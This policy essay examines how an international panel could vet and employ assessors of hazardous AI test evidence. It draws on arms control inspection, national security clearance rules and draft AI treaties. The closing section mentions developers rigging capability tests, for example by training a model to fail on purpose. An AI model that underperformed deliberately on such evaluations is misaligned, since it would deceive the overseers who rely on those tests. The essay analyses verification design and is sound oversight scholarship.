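# Security vetting of international staff who assess hazardous AI evidence

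## Hazardous AI evidence and the people who would judge it

Governments and AI companies test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of the evidence these tests produce is unsafe to publish. An international body might want to make a finding, meaning a formal conclusion that a model has or lacks a specified capability, but it could not publish all of its evidence. A few people, the assessors, would have to examine the evidence and tell everyone else whether it justified the finding.

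States normally choose people for work like this by investigating each candidate's life and then granting or refusing a security clearance. This method works within one country and, with some difficulty, among allies. It fails between rivals because neither government has much reason to trust the other's investigation.

### What the evidence consists of

Hazardous AI evidence is any test result, model output, method or piece of intelligence about an AI model whose disclosure would itself help someone cause harm or would expose a secret. A score on a biology test is usually harmless, but the answers that earned it may amount to instructions for causing harm. The method testers used to draw a capability out of a model is also hazardous, because anyone who learns it can repeat it. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the extreme case because anyone who copies them has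 the capability itself. Intelligence is sensitive because it can expose its source. If a government knows about a foreign model only from an informant, a careful reader of the report may be able to work out who the informant was.

Testers often work with a more dangerous version of a model than the public can use. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced new agreements with AI companies in May, it said that developers frequently give US government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. An assessor who wanted to repeat such a test would need the same version of the model.

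The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, provided a current example on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks. AISI spent five months on the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

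GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Only in April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on a simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

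In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team asked a narrow question, which was whether a model acting alone can discover and exploit an attack path in a company network that has had a security review and contains no planted route. An international finding would probably answer a similarly narrow question. A government that doubted AISI's answer could point out that AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the outset. Determining whether that error explains any of the models' success requires detailed records of what each model tried, in what order, and what worked. AISI can do this, but outsiders can check its answer only by reading the records, and a complete record of a successful run is also a guide to breaking into a security-reviewed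 network.

The difficulty is greater when the targets are real. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges Irregular graded as hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" grade. Irregular left out the technical details because the flaws may still be present in systems people are using, so readers have to trust the company on everything beyond the percentages.

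### Vetting, clearance and need-to-know

Vetting is the investigation of a person's background, finances, contacts and conduct, before they get access to secrets and for as long as they have it. A security clearance is a state's formal decision, following vetting, that the person may see information up to a given level.

The British system has several grades. The lightest check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), covers identity, employment history, the right to work and criminal record. A Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) adds a search of the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and Security Check (SC) clearance adds a credit history check. For Developed Vetting (DV), an investigator interviews the candidate at length, goes through their finances and talks to people who know them. Much of this is meant to find out whether anyone else has a hold on the candidate through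 debt, family, ideology or blackmail.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance may see only the material their task requires. American intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and someone with a Top Secret clearance can see material only in the compartments their work requires. On an AI panel, the same rule might let a specialist in network attacks read the cyber records but not the biology results.

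Each country grants its own security clearances, partly because of which records its investigators can search. AISI tells applicants on its *Careers* page that CTC and SC vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV at least ten. British investigators can search British police and credit records, but they cannot do the same for a decade spent abroad, least of all in a hostile country. According to the notice *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the civil service also screens recruits to AISI's cyber team for people known to have committed fraud in earlier government jobs. This is a sensible check on former British officials, but it will find nothing about someone who has spent a whole career in Delhi or Beijing.

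A state also vets people for loyalty to itself. The US government's vetting guidelines begin with allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks applicants for a post that needs DV eligibility to declare their current nationality, their nationality at birth and any other they hold. These are reasonable questions for someone guarding British secrets. On an international panel, however, loyalty to one government can count against a candidate, because a rival government will worry about anyone the first considers perfectly loyal.

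Governments back security clearances with the threat of prosecution, Britain under the Official Secrets Act and the United States under the Espionage Act. That threat loses most of its force once a leaker is home in a rival state whose government approves of the leak. NATO members rely on one another's clearances under common rules, but they were already allies.

### The international civil servant

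Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and all UN staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from anybody else outside the organisation. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials who answer only to the UN. Member states agree to respect the exclusively international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. A person who works on these terms is an international civil servant. If AI assessors had the same status, an assessor could judge a model from their own country, and their government would have no right to tell them what to conclude.

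The rule can apply to fairly minor conduct that has nothing to do with espionage. A United Nations study of practice under Article 100 in the mid-to-late 1980s includes the case of a staff member who gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without mentioning its source or getting permission from his superiors. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for letting himself become an instrument of unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. The staff member contested the censure before the UN's administrative tribunal.

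Governments resisted the rule in the same years. A group of high-level experts who reviewed the UN's efficiency for the General Assembly concluded that political pressure on staff selection had damaged personnel policy. The Secretary-General complained that states were arresting and detaining UN officials and interfering in their contracts. He believed staff would stay independent as long as they knew the organisation would protect them from interference, prosecution, loss of freedom or death. Staff independence therefore depends on what governments will tolerate, and they would find it harder to tolerate in a dispute over a dangerous AI model than in most UN business.

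Article 100 also does little to protect secrets. Staff promise to take no instructions, but an assessor could keep that promise and still expose secrets by being careless with a laptop. The promise does not require any investigation of an assessor's debts or contacts, and the UN cannot imprison someone who leaks.

### How national AI institutes clear their evaluators

Most of the people who now handle hazardous AI evidence for governments work in national institutes, and the British and American institutes have very different rules.

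AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsors their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by holding Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. Vetting varies by role, and some roles need none. For the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, which ran the Zero Energy test, the recruitment notice requires a criminal record check and BPSS, with a strong preference for people eligible for CTC and higher clearance for some posts. On paper, a foreign engineer could join the team that tests the world's most capable hacking models without one of the higher clearances, although AISI may well restrict some material to people who have one.

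The American counterpart is a unit of NIST that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the unit's new name. Only US citizens can work there, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

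Clearance rules at the American centre differ from post to post. For a job evaluating the offensive cyber abilities of AI models, NIST accepted only applicants who already held a current Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, because the duties required immediate access to classified intelligence. For a job evaluating biological AI models, NIST listed a drug test, a financial disclosure form and suitability for federal employment, but no clearance. Two job notices don't establish a policy, but they suggest that the clearance requirement depends on whether the job involves classified intelligence, not on how hazardous the evidence is. A biological model's output could be extremely dangerous even if no government has classified it, so an international body that copied national practice might vet staff least strictly in the area where a leak would do the most damage.

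CAISSI also falls far short of the ideal of Article 100. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) revealed that in November 2026 its staff were reporting to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The centre's work includes assessing foreign AI systems and analysing global AI competition. A rival government would have good reason to treat its evaluators as capable people working for the other side.

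No international AI body has announced its own clearance system. AISI, CAISSI and similar institutes cooperate as national bodies, each under its own government's rules. There are proposals for an international body that would make findings, but none has been adopted.

### A panel of twelve

In a simple case that combines the difficulties, a developer in state A holds restricted test results suggesting that its new model can break into hardened networks without human help. A is the inspected state. Its rival, state B, has heard about the model and is alarmed. The two governments agree to put the matter to an international panel, whose finding will have force only if both accept it. The panel has twelve assessors: three nationals of A, three of B and six from other states, whom the organisers choose from a pool of 60.

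A worries that the evidence will leak. If one of B's three nationals memorises the method that produced the attacks, B gains the capability that the panel was meant to judge. B worries about being misled, because A's nationals might play down what the model can do and some of the six outsiders might depend on A for money, computing power or protection.

The panel's assessors therefore have to keep the secret and be believed by each rival, and meeting one requirement does little to meet the other. If the panel consisted of twelve citizens of A with the highest clearances, they might never leak anything, but B would dismiss their finding. B would be completely convinced by twelve assessors it had chosen itself, but A would never give them access.

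Current national rules would not produce this panel. If A were the United States and applied CAISSI's citizenship requirement, nine of the twelve would be excluded, including everyone from B. British rules on nationality are much looser, but an assessor who flew in for a three-month review would usually fail the residence requirement for CTC or SC vetting and would fall far short of the ten years' residence for DV.

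A larger panel is also more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor has a 1% chance of leaking and that their decisions are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, for a panel of A's three nationals, and 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, for all twelve assessors. Independence is doubtful, because if B's intelligence service directs one of its three nationals, it may well direct the other two. But the nine additional assessors are the ones who give B a reason to accept the result. A will press for a small panel of people it has cleared itself, while B will want its own experts present with full access to the records.

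## Deciding who employs the assessors

The assessors' employer chooses and pays them, decides how thoroughly to vet them, and can dismiss them. Arms control treaties offer three models. States can send their own officials to inspect each other, create an organisation with its own staff, or borrow inspectors from an existing organisation.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes mutual inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead created its own staff, and about 100 international civil servants enforce the treaty at the Organisation for the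 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the job of checking their compliance to an existing body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was already more than a decade old when the treaty took effect in 1970.

### Whom each model asks states to trust

If states inspect each other, each government relies on people it has already cleared. On the twelve-person panel, A's three nationals would report to A and B's three to B, and neither government would have to trust the other's clearances. But A would have to let three employees of B's government read the evidence, and would assume that they would tell B everything they could remember. The six assessors from other states would have no obvious role, and nobody could settle a disagreement between A's and B's people.

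Disagreement was less of a problem at Votkinsk, where both governments could measure the same missile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector can often just check whether a substance is present. Two honest experts can read the same test records and reach opposite conclusions. If they work for rival governments, each government will suspect that the other's expert was following orders.

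If a treaty creates the staff, the panel can produce one finding, and the six outsiders become ordinary colleagues. But A and B must both trust the organisation's recruiters, its security office and the director who appoints the staff. One bad hire could expose A's secrets and discredit the finding in B. Neither government would give that trust easily, since states have used United Nations posts as cover for spies.

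States that used an existing organisation could examine its record, but they would also take on its pay scales, its members' old quarrels and a staff chosen for different work. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, know how to account for uranium. The agency would have to hire new people to judge a model's hacking ability, and A and B could learn little about them from its record with nuclear inspectors.

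### Evidence from arms control treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it gave about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students two days to search the data for lessons about AI. Several teams studied who does the checking under each treaty, drawing on data about 99 verification mechanisms that states agreed on between 1959 and 2015.

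*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). Among the multilateral mechanisms, 53% use the parties' own inspectors, 26% use a body that the treaty created and 21% use an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues combine the last two categories and find that 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms use an institution, about ten times the bilateral rate of 4.9%.

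One practical reason is that the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, which makes 18,528 pairs of states, far too many for each pair to arrange its own inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

For a disputed AI finding, the most relevant data are on challenge verification, in which a state that suspects another can ask for a check. Institutions handle 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data but only 21% of all mechanisms. States seem to want an outsider when one of them is making an accusation. However, Chennery and colleagues found that states inspecting each other get a closer look at particular items, while institutional inspectors get into wider areas. Assessors reading the records of one AI model would need the closer look.

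These numbers are small. If two of the 13 challenge verifications had gone the other way, institutions would have handled only 7, a bare majority. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, because the same negotiators usually wrote all the mechanisms in a treaty. The effective sample size is closer to the number of treaties, which one team gives as 31 and the other as 33. The database also counts mechanisms that treaties provide for but states may never use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power protects the suspected state. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

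Most importantly, the counts show which model negotiators chose but do not measure which one caught more cheating. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, used the same database to score treaties from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification rules. The top three were START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. The multilateral Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The three treaties ranked highest even though the score also counts the inspectors' independence. Wan and colleagues attribute this to political symmetry, since both sides were equally able and eager to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and strict rules do not guarantee good inspections, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that an international staff brings strict verification.

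The teams drew different recommendations from the data. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. The choice probably depends on who has to be convinced. Governments A and B could rely on their own officials to satisfy themselves, but a finding that has to convince a hundred other governments needs to come from assessors whom neither A nor B employs.

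### Staff in the AI proposals

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin School, distinguishes inspectors from assessors. Inspectors visit sites to confirm that buildings and hardware comply with an agreement, while assessors examine information, such as code, data or a model, to judge whether the state is complying. Inspectors should learn few secrets in a data centre, because they see little besides the layout, the machines and the cables. Assessors are a greater risk because the information they examine can't be wiped from their memory as it can from a computer's.

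Harack and colleagues would put the assessors in a data centre on neutral ground that both sides monitor. The inspected state would agree to what each assessor could see, and the assessor would send out one bit per judgment, in effect a yes or a no. Afterwards the assessor might be banned for several years from working for any state or major AI company. In extreme cases assessors might live and work in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

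They describe the assessor's job without naming an employer, but the ban rules some out. An official on secondment, lent by a government to an international body for a fixed period, could not return to that government. States that inspect each other could not apply the ban at all, because their assessors work for a state throughout.

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. The draft mixes two of the employment models. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve in writing any large training run that the treaty still allows. A Coalition Technical Body tests the finished models with its own officials,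 who are the closest thing in the draft to assessors. The articles set the term of the body's Director-General at four years, renewable once, but include no rules on how the body recruits, vets or pays its other staff.

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives most of the work to a different employer, a new International Superintelligence Agency. According to its annotations, diplomats and technical experts from the signatory countries are expected to staff the agency. The two drafts share much of their wording, so comparing them shows what changes with the employer.

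| | Scher and colleagues | Companion treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The US and China at first, each with a veto | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority vote |
| Who checks large training runs | American and Chinese inspectors and the technical body | The agency's staff |
| Who supplies auditors inside high-risk organisations | The US and China | The agency |
| Who tests new models | The technical body's officials | The agency's officials |
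| Who receives information about declared training runs | The technical body, the US and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |

Challenge inspectors are also agency officials under *Article X* of the companion treaty, while the MIRI draft again does not specify their employer. Under both, the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team.

The companion treaty is one version of an "IAEA for AI", a phrase that can mean either giving the work to the IAEA itself or building a new agency like it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject giving the work to the IAEA. The companion treaty copies parts of the IAEA's voting rules and takes its overall structure from the OPCW. According to its annotations, its drafters could not use an existing agency, as the nuclear treaty's negotiators could, because there is none for AI.

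### What vetting would protect in the MIRI draft

Unlike the companion treaty, Article X of the MIRI draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results. The body may not filter or withhold any of it.

This changes the purpose of vetting. If Chinese intelligence recruited an official of the technical body to secretly send inspection results to Beijing, Beijing would get only what it was going to receive anyway, and the same is true of an American agent and Washington. Vetting would therefore keep the evidence secret only from others, such as a third government, a company or a criminal group. Investigators would still have to look for ties to the two rivals, mainly because an official under Beijing's direction might write a misleading report about a Chinese model.

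The clause gives B the evidence openly, so A no longer has to fear a leak to B. A would find this easier to accept under the MIRI draft than it would today, because the treaty would prohibit both countries from training models above a limit slightly below the state of the art in August 2025. However, existing models would stay in use, and developers could still modify them within limits. A test of one could produce a working method for breaking into networks, which A might not want B to have.

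Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body may give governments a summary of the results when it tests a model, and it must protect sensitive information. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to withhold nothing from Washington and Beijing. The explanation may be that Article X covers information about compliance, while the Article XIII tests exist to show whether the treaty's limits need to change. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes the details of test results as secret by default. If this reading is right, the officials who test models would keep the most hazardous evidence from both governments, and their vetting would have to guard against American and Chinese spies after all. Negotiators would need to settle this before anyone could write vetting rules.

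The companion treaty is clearer. Its agency withholds information about declared training runs from every government unless it finds a violation, though *Article XIII* allows it to give them a summary of test results. As in the MIRI draft, the agency may also share the details if the Director-General judges that this could be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. Because the agency otherwise withholds the evidence from all member states, its vetting would have to guard against every one of them, including those that supply its staff. According to the treaty's own annotations, this design requires more trust, and governments may doubt the agency's independence from its most powerful members.

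### Pay, tenure and conflicts of interest

Any employer would have trouble hiring assessors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control organisations have usually recruited from fields with few private-sector alternatives, but AI specialists have many.

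Twelve assessors would cost $6 million a year at $500,000 each, or $36 million at $3 million each, which is modest by government standards. But international organisations have common pay scales, and an assessor on a market salary could earn several times as much as the director. A post-employment ban like the one Harack and colleagues suggest would add to the cost, because an engineer barred from the industry for three years would give up between $1.5 million and $9 million, and few would agree to that without compensation.

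The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a brain drain and think an AI organisation should learn from it. Turnover is also a security problem when the evidence is hazardous, because people who leave still remember what they saw. If the pool of 60 assessors had the same limit and people left at an even rate, eight or nine would leave each year. Permanent jobs would reduce that number, but the same researchers estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the assessors' practical knowledge would go stale.

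As a partial remedy, Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors see the most sensitive material early in their tenure, then do lower-stakes work while restrictions on them continue. This requires more staff. If each assessor spent two years of a seven-year term on sensitive evidence, an organisation would need 42 assessors to keep twelve on that work at any time.

The best-qualified candidates would often have a stake in the result. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. Almost everyone in that group works or recently worked for the company under assessment or a competitor. A former employee may own shares in the company, and a competitor's engineer may gain if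 the panel finds its model dangerous. Low pay makes this worse, because a company can legally reward a helpful assessor with a job offer a year later.

An employer could make assessors sell their shares and stand aside from cases that involve a former employer. If these rules were strictly extended to competitors, they would exclude nearly all of Luan's 150. But an assessor does not need to know how to build a frontier model. A good network security specialist who has never worked for an AI developer can judge whether a recorded attack succeeded. Developers' experience matters more when the panel has to decide whether the testers drew out everything a model could do, as it must before finding that a model lacks a capability. The panel could hear the developers' engineers as witnesses on that question without giving them a vote.

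## Deciding how much each assessor has to see

Before anyone vets the twelve assessors, the organisers should decide which of them need to see the dangerous material. A background check makes a leak less likely, but a person who has never seen a working attack method cannot leak it. In the earlier illustration, going from twelve readers to three lowered the chance of a leak from about 11% to about 3%. To reach 3% with twelve readers, vetting would have to cut each person's risk from 1% to 0.25%. Halving that risk would still leave an almost 6% chance of a leak.

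Removing documents helps in the same way. If the panel can reach its finding without the list of commands the model typed, that list can stay where it is, and nobody has to guard a second copy. Having fewer readers also means the two governments have fewer people to disagree about.

### From the finding to the evidence

The organisers can start from the sentence the panel might eventually sign, for example that A's model can break into a hardened company network without human help. They split it into separate claims and look for the least revealing evidence that would support each one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties in checking another country's AI evaluation: making sure the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the test effective. For the panel's finding,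 the claims might be these:

- **The testers used the developer's real model.** A computer can reduce the model's weights to a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single bit. Assessors can compare fingerprints without seeing the weights.
- **The network was hardened and had no planted route.** Assessors need the network's plans and an independent security review.
- **No human helped.** Connection logs show who had access to the test machines and when, without showing what the model typed.
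- **The model got in.** The testers can hide a random code word on the target machine and check whether the model brings it back.
- **A setup error does not explain the success.** Someone has to read the raw records, as in AISI's Zero Energy test.

Only the last claim requires the most hazardous evidence. The organisers can sort the evidence into three tiers: scores (including fingerprints, logs and code words), test design, and raw outputs. No claim requires an assessor to have the weights, so those stay on the test machines.

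For the twelve-person panel, the assignment could look like this:

| | Scores | Test design | Raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nationals of A | Yes | After the test | No |
| Three nationals of B | Yes | Before the test | No |
| Three readers from other states | Yes | Before the test | Yes |
| Three more from other states | Yes | No | No |

A's nationals see the test design later because an early look could help A's developer train the model to do badly on the test. B's nationals see it early because B is worried about a rigged test, and they can object to a bad design before anyone runs it. A's nationals could read the raw outputs without adding much risk for A, which already has them, but B would give their opinion little weight.

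B gives up the most under this plan, since none of its nationals sees how the model got in. But adding even one of them to the three readers would raise the chance of a leak from 3% to just over half, if there is a 50% chance that this person reports to B's intelligence service.

B's nationals could instead send the readers written questions, such as whether the model used the access that the setup error gave it. The readers would give yes-or-no answers, much like the one-bit judgments that Harack and colleagues propose. The panel would have to limit the number and subject of the questions, because twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million.

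### Weapon designs in South Africa, Iraq and Libya

The IAEA has had to investigate nuclear weapons without showing its staff how to build them. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency does not formally vet its inspectors, who typically include nationals of more than 100 states without nuclear weapons. Kelley, an American weapon engineer, inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the agency, and much of his account concerns his own work.

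South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and it invited the IAEA to check. The agency's statute forbids it to spread weapon designs. IAEA inspectors spent hundreds of person-days accounting for uranium, while Kelley, the agency's only vetted weapon engineer, investigated the weapons in about 30 person-days. South Africa also put its foreign suppliers and military delivery systems off limits, but Kelley thinks neither restriction impeded the work.

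This kept the designs from the rest of the staff, but other governments had to rely on one American's judgment of the weapons. Nobody can easily review that judgment now, because in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work, and it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

In Libya the group was almost as small. The Libyan government revealed in December 2003 that it had drawings for a nuclear device, which had come from Pakistan. Kelley and a French weapon engineer had one day to study them before they went to secure storage in the United States and Britain, because the IAEA had no procedures for protecting them. The two inspectors worked out what machine tools and explosives Libya would need to build the device, and used this to choose which sites to visit. They visited about 20 and found no sign that Libya had started to build a weapon.

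Their secrecy obligations also limited what they could tell everyone else. They could neither confirm nor deny that the drawings were accurate. They concluded only that the drawings were consistent with an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core, and that the IAEA could not determine whether the device would work. Other governments therefore learned that Libya had cooperated, but not how close the drawings had brought it to a bomb.

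From 1991, the IAEA relied on outside specialists in Iraq. Those who investigated weapons came largely from the nuclear laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries. The most important experts on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons, but they were Britain's partners in the enrichment company Urenco, so their experts already knew the technology.

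The best-documented dispute over access came in December 2002, when Iraq sent the UN Security Council a weapons declaration of about 12,000 pages. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, arranged to receive the full text, and the ten elected members were to get a censored one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. The Council's president said access would go to members with "the expertise to assess the risk" of proliferation. UN officials said only the permanent five had that expertise, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*.

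UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA prepared the censored version of Iraq's weapons declaration, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA confirmed that it had cut parts of the nuclear section. The ten elected members received about 3,500 pages, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Syria, one of the ten, sent its copy back and refused to be a party to the Council's conclusions. Norway also complained of favouritism, PBS (2002) reported. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the episode "unfortunate", according to The Irish Times' *Annan unhappy with handling of Iraq dossier*.

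Syria may have wanted to stay out of the matter anyway, but the Council had given it a good reason to. The American ambassador accused Iraq of "deception and concealment", according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002), and Syria could not check this against the full text. The inspectors found no renewed nuclear weapons programme, and Kelley notes that an American survey after the 2003 invasion confirmed nearly all of their findings on nuclear weapons. Censoring the text kept dangerous details from ten governments, but it also left them unable to test a claim that helped to start a war.

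The restriction did not keep the details secret. After the invasion, a US Army office put uncensored parts of an earlier Iraqi declaration, including information on bomb design, on its website, and the IAEA asked the United States to take them down.

### The Trilateral Initiative and information barriers

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let inspectors from any country check secret material, and developed methods for verifying plutonium from dismantled warheads. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the parties considered every possible measurement method and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

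They settled on an information barrier, a system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with a public threshold and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three questions it was to answer:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Weapon plutonium is generally at least 93% plutonium-239, so it would pass.
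3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The container goes into a shielded enclosure, where detectors record its neutrons and gamma rays. Computers without hard drives analyse the readings and keep them only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a device called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the numbers from a non-secret sample. The measuring equipment gets no signal about which mode is on, so it should work the same way in both.

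The inspected state would build the equipment and certify that it leaked no secret information. The IAEA would then have to satisfy itself that the equipment's readings were genuine, which Shea called its "most challenging" task. Inspectors usually test an instrument on samples from the stock they are checking, but here those samples were secret. The parties planned to supply non-secret plutonium samples instead, some that would pass and others that would fail, but Langner and colleagues point out that such samples cannot fully represent warhead parts. Engineers working on two American prototypes also lost a lot of time to faults that appeared only in secure mode, when they had no diagnostic information. An inspector in the same position could not have distinguished a fault from deliberate deception.

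In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and ended it without putting it into practice. Laura Rockwood, in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, takes the project as proof that the IAEA can verify classified material without access to secrets. Kelley is more sceptical. He writes that Russia and the United States might have accepted the system's loopholes between themselves, but that the risk of design information reaching inspectors from states without nuclear weapons seemed too great. The engineers may well have solved most of the technical problem, but neither government ever had to rely on their solution to protect real secrets.

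### How far the nuclear analogy holds

An AI panel could use its own information barrier, a sealed computer that runs the agreed test and reports only whether the model succeeded in, say, at least ten of twelve runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that could run only code both sides had approved. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also want small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They caution that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or stress-tested.

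Even a perfect information barrier would be less useful for AI than for plutonium. A plutonium isotope ratio below 0.1 has the same physical meaning in any laboratory, but ten successes out of twelve could mean that the model is dangerous or that the network was easy. Assessors couldn't determine which from the barrier's output, so someone would still have to study the test design.

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with the right preparation, inspecting the chips that train AI models would raise secrecy concerns no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His conclusion is less reassuring for a panel that has to read a model's most dangerous outputs, because inspectors can check chips without reading them.

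The nationality rule transfers even less well to AI. Limiting access to bomb designs to nationals of nuclear states excludes most of the world, but the five recognised nuclear powers include both allies and rivals. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. If only those two countries counted as having the capability, the twelve-person panel would lose its six members from other countries, leaving three Americans and three Chinese to judge an American or a Chinese model.

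The nuclear rule would also protect against the wrong people. It exists mainly to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, and a Russian weapon designer learns relatively little from an American explanation of how an implosion works. In the AI dispute, A most fears B, which may be only months from the same capability and could use A's method at once. The rule would also exclude outsiders, who are the people A and B are most likely to agree on as assessors.

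Outsiders are still a risk, since a third government or a criminal group could also use a method for breaking into networks. A better test would be how much a particular assessor would learn from the evidence. An experienced network security specialist already knows most of the techniques in an attack record, much as the German and Dutch centrifuge experts already knew the technology they were looking for in Iraq. But if the model has found an entirely new flaw, even the specialist will learn something dangerous from the record.

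### Detecting a rigged test

An assessor who sees too little may approve a rigged test. A developer could submit a weaker model, train the real one to fail on purpose, or alter the results. Warhead inspectors have the same problem. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors who cannot open a weapon may have no way to prove their assessment correct. They call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand" and conclude that verification has to tolerate some uncertainty.

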